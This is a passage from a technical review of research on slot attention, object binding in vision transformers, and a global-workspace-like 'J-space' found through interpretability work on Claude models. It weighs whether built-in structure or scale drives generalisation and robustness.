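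This may also explain why the LSTM and the transformer seemed to memorise in Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's addition experiment. They had only a few different numbers to add, so memorising was easy.

In one condition, the network received a few solved examples instead of a description and had to infer the task from them. It still scored 0.97 on withheld tasks in a family with 16 blocks. A linear decoder could not recover the mixture of blocks from the examples ($R^2$ of −0.23, worse than guessing the average), but it could recover the mixture from the network's third hidden layer ($R^2$ of 0.90). The network had separated the blocks without any module or slot to hold them. Bengio had hoped that a small conscious state would bring about this kind of reorganisation.

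However, the training data must meet some conditions. Generalisation failed when a block never appeared in training, and it suffered when some blocks were rare. It also failed when the blocks fell into two groups that never mixed, because different task families can then produce identical training data. No learner, whether a modular network or a perceptron, can then be sure of the right answer when blocks from both groups are mixed.

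*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of image data separately from its variety. It found that generalisation was driven by variety, especially the share of possible combinations that appeared in training, rather than by quantity. The pretrained image models it tested did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. In the sceptics' argument, "scale" is therefore shorthand for data that cover enough combinations, and a million similar photographs may not cover enough of them.

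Together these experiments refute the claim that compositional generalisation requires built-in modules. But architecture still affects how much data a network needs to generalise, since Transformers needed less than perceptrons in Redhardt and colleagues' tests. A workspace might therefore still help when varied data are scarce. The controlled scaling experiments also used synthetic tasks, because nobody knows the building blocks of real-world data well enough to measure how many combinations a dataset covers. A new combination of clean inputs is only one kind of distribution shift, so a network could pass these tests and still fail on blurred photographs.

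### Which patches belong together

Slot attention builds in the assumption that a scene consists of objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether ordinary image models already group the parts of an object. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, 1,369 of them in these experiments, and computes a vector for each. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the states of a frozen model, to judge whether two patches with vectors $x$ and $y$ belong to the same object:

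$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\bigl(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\bigr)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out a few directions in the two vectors, the product measures how well they match, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. This is similar to how attention compares a query with a key, so the transformer's own layers could in principle use the same information.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The results for four models of similar size, as a percentage of correct judgements, were:

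| Model | Training goal | Accuracy | Gain over "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

The DINOv2 probe removes almost two thirds of the baseline's errors, and the MAE probe about a seventh. A smaller DINOv2 model scored 86.7%, above the large models with other training goals, and the largest DINOv2 model scored 88.8%, slightly below the one in the table. The training goal evidently matters more here than the number of weights, although the models also differ in their training data. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, that scale is enough, but fits a more careful version, that designers should choose the training goal and leave the architecture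 alone.

The probe's success comes from more than recognising classes of object, since a probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse. In a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly separated the individual cars, and the later layers grouped them together again as cars.

To see whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained the component that outlines individual objects. Its overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the model's error on its original training goal rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Shuffling may also have damaged other information in that part of the vectors, and they say they have not established a causal link between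 object binding and performance on other tasks. They still suggest that better training goals or small changes to the transformer could fix binding failures without slots.

A single accuracy figure makes the grouping look more complete than it is. Most pairs of patches from one object lie near each other, which lets a probe do well just by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's output for two patches of one object depends on the distance $d$ between them, and fitted the curve

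$$P(\text{same object}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with a length scale $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches. CLIP showed a similar decline. The probe correctly classified 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. It was also 12 to 13 points less accurate at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes.

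Pretrained image models supply a good deal of object structure, but this structure is weakest for large objects and for several objects of the same kind. Separate slots might help in the second case, such as a scene with five similar cups. Testing this requires comparing slots directly with pretrained features, because a probe can't show whether slots help.

### The Jacobian lens

The closest thing to a direct test of the sceptics' prediction comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in the company's language model, Claude, a transformer that was not designed to have one. They worked mainly with Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

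At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ converts this vector into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The vectors in the middle layers have no such ready translation. Gurnee and colleagues constructed one, the Jacobian lens, from the effect that a middle vector has on what the model will say:

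1. They ran the model on 1,000 short passages of ordinary text.
2. For each passage, they computed how a tiny change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at the same position and at every later one. A Jacobian is the matrix that holds these rates of change.
3. They averaged the matrices over positions and passages, which left one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

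4. To read a middle vector $h_\ell$, they multiplied it by this matrix and applied the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The result is a ranked list of the words that the vector would tend to make the model output, now or later, in an average context. Averaging makes the method useful because a vector may affect the next word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. Only a vector that promotes a word across many contexts will score well on average.

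Each token has its own direction in each layer, a row of $W_UJ_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce with nonnegative weights. The J-space is a set of patterns in the same units that carry everything else, not a separate part of the network.

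The lens can also write. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the experimenters put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off how strongly each is present as $c=V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and swap the two values:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\bigl(\text{swap}(c)-c\bigr)$$

If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 0.2, "spider" now has a strength of 0.2 and "ant" a strength of 5. Everything outside those two directions is unchanged.

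### Five tests of a workspace

People can talk about the contents of their consciousness, control them deliberately, reason with them, and use them in many different tasks. These contents make up only a small part of what the brain processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space for each of these properties.

The researchers first tested verbal report. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer", which already ranked high in the lens output just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is nearly guaranteed, because the lens finds directions that affect what the model says. A better test used concept vectors obtained without the lens. The J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in these vectors. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the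 J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

To test control, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" as the model copied the sentence. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A topic appeared less when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more than when it was given no instruction.

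The reasoning tests used questions with an unstated middle step. The models complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" before the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6". Over 50 prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of the two larger models. The swap also took effect at an earlier layer than a direct swap of the answers did, so the "ant" direction wasn't simply encoding the answer "6".

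Here too, comparing the J-space with the rest of the vector is more informative than the success rate alone. The researchers obtained representations of the middle step without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these representations changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence had been passing through the J-space.

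To test flexible use, Anthropic's researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about different facts. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example of replacing France with China. The same edit changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. Anthropic takes this as a sign that all four answers draw on one shared representation, since a single edit could have changed only one of four separate copies. This example was among the more successful swaps. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for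 them.

Selectivity is the most distinctive of the five properties. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another's. When "French" replaced "Spanish", the model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model represented the language in more than one form, and only some tasks used the copy in the J-space.

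A second experiment showed information entering the J-space on demand. The model has to track how many characters a line contains to break lines in the right place, and it did so without the count appearing in the lens. Number words appeared there only when the question required the count. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the reported length of a line from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

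### Capacity and broadcast

The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens shows little that makes sense, and in later ones it mostly shows the next word. In this middle range, about 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the vectors.

Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after it had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The J-space evidently represented the category through many overlapping words. When the list switched to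 colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for broadcast in the network's weights. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, specialised in copying J-space contents. In another experiment, they inserted a concept into the J-space and asked the model what it detected. Switching off the top 1% of those heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

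### What the model can do without its J-space

The researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest directions at each position across a band of middle layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt internal processing and not the output itself. They then tested the model on fourteen kinds of task.

Performance on sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected, even with the widest band. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Performance on summaries, translation, analogies, simple ciphers, recall of trivia and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working, apparently because the written steps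 did what the J-space otherwise does.

Performance fell on trivia recall but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the division isn't quite between easy and hard tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters when an intermediate result has to go to a process that depends on the context, but they admit they can't predict in advance which tasks will need it.

### How closely this matches the theory

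The J-space existed before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. This is the best available result for the sceptics, because training had produced, at least in function, a design that VanRullen and Kanai proposed to engineer.

The structure of the J-space matches global workspace theory less well. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialists that compete to enter it. Broadcast happens once, as information moves up through the layers, whereas in the brain it depends on feedback loops. The lens mostly detects concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words that a reader has to put together. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. The researchers studied only large, fully developed models, so they do not know how the J-space changes with model size, which leaves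 a gap in any argument that scale produces it.

It is also unclear whether contents enter the J-space through "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing jump that marks conscious perception in the brain. To test this, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the internal state followed the proportions smoothly. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it settled on one country or the other and switched at a threshold. But the whole state switched this way, and the J-space part did so only somewhat more sharply, so the jump isn't specific to the workspace.

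This experiment answered a request from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, the first of whom helped develop the theory. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark. They find it most interesting that training produced the workspace, whereas designs such as Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's impose one. They suggest that brains and machines may converge on the same solution to flexible processing. They also list differences from the brain. The J-space seems to hold more than the three or four items usual in human working memory, although they accept that the true number of separate ideas is smaller than 25. It also has no dedicated units and no activity that sustains itself without input.

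An experiment prompted by the commentary suggests that the J-space plays a role in control as well as reasoning. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France correctly, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country.

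### From a workspace to reliability

Even if Claude is robust and well calibrated and has a workspace, the workspace may not be what makes it reliable. Training on huge and varied datasets gives a model broader knowledge and better features, and perhaps a workspace too, and any of these could account for its reliability. Comparing small and large models wouldn't separate their effects, because all three would tend to improve together.

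The suppression experiments don't distinguish between them either. Like He and Wu's test of switching off a workspace, they show what a trained model depends on, but not how well a model trained without a J-space would do. The tasks that models could still do under suppression include classification and multiple-choice questions, which researchers often use to measure robustness and calibration. The J-space may still contribute to reliability on those tasks, but accuracy on their ordinary versions doesn't show it.

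These results are also hard to apply to built-in workspaces because information can bypass the J-space, so it is not a strict bottleneck. Over nine tenths of the variance lies outside it, and the model continues a Spanish passage correctly whatever the J-space contains. One argument for a narrow channel is that it forces a network to discard noise, but a channel that the network can bypass cannot force it to. Evidence that Claude copes well with noisy inputs would therefore be weak support for a design that forces information through four slots, and a failure of that design would be only weak evidence against the usefulness of the J-space.

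Dehaene and Naccache call for testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge, which would bear directly on calibration. The evidence so far is only suggestive. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept. When the concept appeared in the J-space anyway, words such as "fail" appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before assistant training. They caution that the instruction alone might have produced these words, without the model detecting an actual failure.

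A more direct experiment would suppress the J-space while the model answers multiple-choice questions, make random changes of the same size as a control, and compare ECE and type-2 AUROC. Since suppression hardly changes accuracy on such questions, a fall in AUROC would be fairly clear evidence that the model's confidence depends on its workspace. Testing whether a workspace improves networks would require training runs that differ only in whether one forms, and Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know when in training that happens.

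## Whether slots contain the damage when one object changes

Goyal and Bengio argue for modules on the assumption that most shifts in the data come from a change in only a few causes. If so, a network with separate parts should lose accuracy only in the part that handles whatever changed. An experimenter can easily test this with slot models by recoloring one object in a picture and checking whether the network still describes the others correctly.

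### How slot attention works

A slot model starts with an ordinary image network, which turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region. The procedure that Locatello and colleagues introduced then sorts these features into slots:

1. The network draws a random starting value for each slot. All slots use the same bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread come from training.
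2. Each slot supplies a query, and each feature supplies a key and a value. The network scores every feature against every slot.
3. For each feature, a softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one across the slots.
4. Each slot takes a weighted mean of the features' values, with weights in proportion to its shares.
5. A recurrent unit, with the same weights for every slot, combines this mean with the slot's previous contents.
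6. The network repeats steps 2 to 5, usually for three rounds in total.

If $M_{ij}$ is the score of feature $i$ for slot $j$ and $v_i$ is the feature's value, steps 3 and 4 are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the slot's share of the feature and $u_j$ is the mean that goes to the recurrent unit.

If a feature has a score of 2 for one slot and 0 for another, the first slot's share is $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.88$ and the second's is 0.12. If the second slot's score also rose to 2, each would get half. One slot's share of a feature can therefore grow only if the other's shrinks. In ordinary attention, each slot would divide its own weight among the features, so both slots could concentrate on the same object.

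Suppose the picture has two more features, one with scores of 0 and 2 and one with scores of 1 and 1. The first slot's shares of the three features are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50. Dividing each share by their sum, 1.5, gives the features weights of 59%, 8% and 33% in the slot's weighted mean. The first slot now resembles the first feature more closely and will usually get a larger share of it in the next round.

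Training needs no object labels. A decoder produces a separate image from each slot and a mask that marks where that image should appear. A second softmax turns the masks into weights that sum to one at each pixel, and the network uses these weights to add the images together. Training penalises the squared difference between the combined image and the original.

Locatello and colleagues also ran something close to a matched control, in which a basic multilayer network filled the slots without competition. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six solid objects, the adjusted Rand index (1 means perfect separation of the objects) fell from 0.99 to 0.60. On scenes of three Tetris pieces it fell from nearly 1 to 0.25, though the control's results varied widely between training runs. The competition therefore separates objects, at least in familiar scenes.

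### Why a change should stay in one slot

If a red cube beside a green ball turns an unfamiliar shade of orange, the features in the cube's region change, but the ball's slot takes little from that region. A predictor that estimates the ball's size from the ball's slot should therefore receive almost the same input as before. In a network that represents the whole scene with one vector, any number in the vector may depend on both objects, so the unfamiliar colour could change all the numbers.

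The design makes containment likely but doesn't guarantee it. Shares are rarely exactly zero, and in the example above, 8% of the first slot's content still comes from a feature that mostly belongs to the other slot. The image network also mixes information from neighbouring regions before it reaches the slots. And if an unfamiliar object matches no slot well, several slots could each take a piece of it.

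### A study of 250 models

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested containment along with two related ideas. Their three hypotheses were:

- Learning to separate objects without labels produces representations that are useful for other tasks.
- A shift that affects one object does not affect the representations of the others.
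- Models that separate objects are generally robust even to shifts that affect the whole scene.

They trained four object-centric methods: Slot Attention; MONet and GENESIS, which pick out objects one after another; and SPACE, which ties its slots to positions on a grid. The baselines were two kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a whole picture into a single noisy vector and redraws the picture from it. They trained each object-centric method ten times and each VAE five times on each of five datasets, for a total of 250 models and about 1.44 years of computing on one graphics processor.

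All five datasets are synthetic: CLEVR6, Tetrominoes (Tetris pieces), Multi-dSprites (flat shapes that may overlap), Shapestacks (towers of blocks), and Objects Room (solid objects in a room). Objects Room has no labels for the objects' properties, so it could only show how well the models separated objects.

Dittadi and colleagues froze each trained model and used its outputs for 10,000 images to train a small predictor of the objects' properties. They then tested the predictor on 2,000 other images. For slot models, they applied the same predictor to each slot separately. Because slots have no fixed order, they matched the predictions to the real objects to minimize the total error. They measured accuracy for categorical properties such as shape and $R^2$ for numerical properties such as position.

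The first hypothesis held on familiar images. Predictors recovered most properties accurately from the slots, and models that separated objects better gave better predictions on every labelled dataset. Predictions from the VAEs were generally worse, though sometimes only slightly.

The experimenters then altered the test images, without retraining the image models:

| Change | How they made it | Effect on separating the objects |
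|---|---|---|
| New colour | Randomly altered the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of one object | Usually little or none |
| New texture | Repainted one object in the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Moderate loss in some cases |
| New shape | Added a triangle to scenes of ellipses, squares and hearts | Usually little or none |
| Occlusion | Covered part of the scene with a grey square, 40% of the image's height and width | Generally slight |
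| Extra objects | Put more objects in a CLEVR scene than the six allowed in training | Similar to occlusion |
| Cropping | Cut out the middle two thirds in each direction and enlarged it | Often a large loss |

The occlusion test is mild because the square covers 16% of the image and sits at whichever of five random positions hides the least of the objects. Cropping is harsher, since it discards more than half of the image and enlarges the rest by a factor of 1.5.

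### When one object changed

The second hypothesis mostly held. After a change to one object, predictions for the unchanged objects stayed about as good as before, while predictions for the changed object were often much worse. In many cases, the models still separated the objects after a change in colour or texture but reconstructed the image poorly, so a poor reconstruction might help to flag an unfamiliar object. However, Slot Attention became somewhat worse at separating the Tetris pieces.

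When Dittadi and colleagues changed an object's colour or texture, they didn't test predictions of its colour or material, so the errors were in properties they hadn't changed, such as shape, size and position. The slots kept the damage from reaching other objects, but an unusual colour could still corrupt the information about shape within the affected slot.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes the same problem in VAEs trained on pictures of a robot finger and a coloured cube. Some separated colour from rotation perfectly on familiar images but still very often got the rotation wrong when the cube had a new colour. Adding random noise to the training images, which doesn't require slots, helped a great deal with both new colours and photographs of the real robot.

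Dittadi and colleagues also retrained the predictors on the altered images, which barely improved the results. They concluded that the shift had damaged the representation, not just the predictor's ability to decode it. Their appendix weakens this conclusion for single objects, because they left the changed objects out of the retraining. The predictor therefore never learned to decode a slot holding, for example, a repainted cube, and the slot might still contain the cube's shape in a different form.

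It's also unclear how much the slots contribute to this containment. The slot models contained changes to one object well, but the VAEs showed a similar pattern. Because the VAEs often did little better than a constant guess that ignored the image, the study doesn't show whether such changes spread further without slots.

### When the whole scene changed

The third hypothesis held only in part. Models could often still separate the objects, but their predictions of the objects' properties got worse, in many cases substantially. The decline was similar to that for the changed object in the earlier tests. This makes sense because cropping and enlarging a scene changes every object in it, and so affects every slot.

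Retraining the predictors helped slightly here but did not restore the original scores. This time the retraining included all the objects, so the result is better evidence that the representations had lost information. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since no model can recover the shape of an object that a grey square hides completely.

The methods differed most visibly when scenes had extra objects. SPACE handled these scenes very well. Slot Attention sometimes failed, even with more slots, although running more rounds of attention seemed promising. The VAEs, which have no built-in way to represent separate objects, often reconstructed the right number of objects but got details such as colour or size wrong. This surprised Dittadi and colleagues, who still rated some of the slot models well above the VAEs on this test.

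### The limits of the comparison

Every dataset in the study is synthetic, and the objects' properties are independent of one another, whereas in a real kitchen the cups tend to be near the sink. Dittadi and colleagues also list as limitations the narrow choice of models, the small number of shifts and the single type of task. They had to rebuild or adapt all four methods and choose settings for datasets that nobody had tried the methods on.

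In the thesis, Dittadi discusses other reasons why slot models are difficult to compare with models that have no slots. The experimenters gave each VAE a vector of 64 numbers for every slot that a slot model would have had, but the models still aren't equivalent, because a VAE must draw the whole picture at once, while most slot models draw one object at a time with a simpler decoder. The VAEs were therefore fairly large, though the largest slot models had a comparable number of weights.

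The prediction task also suits slots. A slot model's predictor handles one object at a time and can reuse the same weights for each. A VAE's predictor needs a much larger input and output because it must list every object at once. In one version of the test, it also had to learn to sort the objects into a standard order, though sorting helps the VAE too, because an object's place in the order gives some information about its properties. With more objects than in training, the VAE's predictor must extrapolate, while the slot model uses more slots for matching. Dittadi calls the comparison "arguably still not entirely fair", and it is not a matched control.

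In a later experiment, which the thesis summarises, Papa, Winther and Dittadi gave the objects complex textures. They found that more accurate redrawing no longer went with better predictions, although better separation of the objects still did. This raises a doubt about redrawing as a training goal, because on realistic images a model might use much of its capacity on surface details that few tasks need.

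### When generalisation is provable

A separate line of work asks when a slot model must succeed on new combinations of familiar objects. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that an autoencoder will do so under certain conditions. Training has to show every possible state of each object, though not every combination, and any blend of two training scenes must itself be a possible training scene. The other main conditions are:

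- Each pixel depends on at most one object, and the parts of an object share information with one another.
- The decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the drawings: $\hat f(z)=\sum_k\varphi_k(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the content of slot $k$ and $\varphi_k$ turns it into a picture.
- The encoder, which fills the slots, correctly recovers the slots from any picture the decoder can draw, including unfamiliar combinations.

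The decoder generalises because it draws a triangle the same way whatever else is in the scene. If it can draw each object alone, it can draw any combination. The encoder is not guaranteed to generalise, because it receives the whole picture at once and ordinary training never corrects its mistakes on unseen combinations.

Wiedemer and colleagues therefore added a training step. They take two training images, mix their slots, draw the resulting scene and encode it again. The penalty is the difference between the slots that went in and those that came out:

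$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb E\,\bigl\|\hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the encoder and $z'$ is the mixed set of slots. This is a form of cycle-consistency applied to scenes that the network itself generates.

Standard Slot Attention violates these conditions. Its masks compete for each pixel, so the image decoded from one slot depends on the other slots, and its random starting values make the encoder's output vary. Wiedemer and colleagues fixed these problems one at a time, using images of two simple shapes that never overlap. The scores below are $R^2$ values. "Object information" measures how well the objects' true properties can be predicted from the slots.

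| Model | Object information, familiar combinations | Object information, new combinations | Redrawing, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With separate drawings added together | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the extra training step as well | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The near-perfect score on familiar images could not have been used to predict the drop on new combinations. Changing the decoder alone made almost no difference, so most of the problem was in the encoder. Slots alone are evidently not enough to prevent the drop, even when the images contain only two shapes on a black background.

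Real images break the conditions. A cup in front of a plate hides part of it, so the pixels along the cup's edge depend on both objects. Shadows and reflections also make one object's appearance depend on another's, and a lamp affects how everything in the room looks. No real dataset shows every object in every possible state.

The theorem also doesn't cover most of the shifts in Dittadi and colleagues' study. A cube in a new colour is a new object state rather than a new combination of familiar ones, and the proof assumes a fixed number of slots. The good results for unchanged objects have therefore been shown only by experiment.

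### Objects that interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the requirement that objects never affect each other's pixels. They start from the idea that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. Moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, but a cylinder reflected in a shiny cube leaves both objects intact. They allow each image to be a sum of separate drawings plus simple interaction terms:

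$$f(z)=\sum_k f^k(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n}c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The second sum is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ whose terms multiply properties from different slots. Because the degree is fixed, a limited range of combinations can determine how two objects interact in all the others, just as two points determine a straight line. Brady and colleagues proved their results for $n$ up to 2. The results still require an encoder that works on unseen combinations, and the experiments only tested whether the model separated objects in familiar ones.

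*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a designer generally can't build the required structure directly into an encoder, because it depends on the geometry of the images, including those missing from training. A designer can build the matching structure into a decoder, where its form is the same for every dataset. Training may still produce the structure in an encoder, but this isn't guaranteed.

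They tested this on photorealistic computer-generated scenes with one or two animals, and withheld certain combinations from training. Slot Attention was one of two ways of filling the slots. The other was a standard transformer, which also produces slots but doesn't make them compete for features. These are the percentages of correct answers on the withheld combinations:

| Way of filling the slots | Training goal | New pairs of animals | New animal and texture | New animal and background |
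|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Name the contents | 98.0 | 53.2 | Near 0 |
| Transformer | Name the contents | 95.9 | 64.8 | Near 0 |
| Transformer | Redraw the image | 99.9 | 56.3 | 7.9 |

All the models scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. They also did well on new pairs of animals. The animals never overlapped in these images, so each pixel depended on only one of them. The models failed almost completely on new combinations of animal and background, where the animal hides part of the background. Slot Attention had no clear advantage over the transformer, which suggests that competition between slots contributes little to this kind of generalisation.

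One wrong label made the whole answer wrong. A score near zero therefore doesn't show whether the models still recognised the animals and failed only on the background, which would have been a kind of containment.

The models trained to redraw images could improve without new data. Brady and colleagues mixed the slots of familiar images and trained the encoder on the resulting pictures, much as Wiedemer and colleagues had done, which greatly improved results on new backgrounds. They improved results further by starting with the encoder's slots for each test image and adjusting them until the decoder's output matched the image. Adjusting the slots also helped with new textures, which mixing could not do because an animal and its texture share a slot.

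Image encoders pretrained on large collections also did much better on new backgrounds, and somewhat better on new textures, without any of these extra steps. Brady and colleagues accept that scale can make up for missing structure, though this takes far more data. This fits the sceptics' view, and it means that slot models built on frozen pretrained features are a more demanding test of what slots add than models trained from scratch.

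## Whether slots add robustness to pretrained image features

Slot models trained from scratch do poorly on realistic images, so since about 2023 researchers have mostly built them on large pretrained image models. DINOSAUR, a design that many later ones follow, uses patch vectors from the image model DINO and keeps DINO's weights frozen. Slot attention groups the patch vectors into a few slots, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the vectors from the slots. Because the decoder reconstructs these vectors instead of pixels, training puts less pressure on the slots to store surface detail. DINOSAURv2 is the same design with DINOv2.

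Such a model may handle unfamiliar pictures well simply because DINOv2 does. Li and colleagues found that DINOv2's patch vectors already indicate, to a considerable extent, which patches belong to the same object. A matched control for slots therefore needs the same frozen features, extra training and readout (the network trained on top to produce answers or actions). Most comparisons match only some of these.

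### Planning with slots, patches or a single vector

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, compared three world models that represent the scene differently:

- SlotContrast-WM uses three or four slots, which slot attention extracts from frozen DINOv3 features.
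- DINO-WM uses the whole grid of frozen DINOv2 patch vectors.
- LeWM uses one vector for the whole scene, from an image network trained together with the world model.

The models were tested on two simulated tasks. In PushT, a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and random actions succeed 2% of the time. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to within 4 cm of a target, and random actions succeed 48% of the time.

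All three models had the same planner. It draws 300 sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draws new sequences similar to those. It does this for 30 rounds. "Closest" means the lowest value of

$$J=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|\hat z_k-z_k^{\text{goal}}\bigr\|^2$$

where $\hat z_k$ is a predicted vector and $z_k^{\text{goal}}$ the matching vector for the goal image. $K$ is the number of slots for SlotContrast-WM, the number of patches for DINO-WM, and 1 for LeWM.

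After training each model on scenes with one fixed appearance, Nazirjonov and colleagues changed one feature of the scene at a time:

| Change | Slots | Patches | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, appearance of objects | Highest success | Moderate loss | Collapse |
| PushT, background colour | Difficult | Difficult | Largest loss |
| PushT, shape of objects | Failure | Failure | Failure |
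| Cube, colour or size of objects | Near normal | Near normal | Fairly robust |
| Cube, floor colour or camera angle | Near normal | Near normal | Close to random |

Slots performed best, with patches close behind, and Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those features, because LeWM, unlike DINO-WM, both lacks them and compresses the scene into one vector. The comparison between slots and patches isn't quite matched either. The slots use DINOv3, which is newer than the DINOv2 model used for the patches and could account for the slots' small lead.

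The planner's cost function may also favour slots. The background covers most of the patches in PushT but needs only one of the four slots, so errors in predicting it count for more in DINO-WM's cost function than they do with slots. The Cube results are hard to interpret because SlotContrast-WM succeeded in 72.7% of familiar cases, only 25 percentage points more than random actions.

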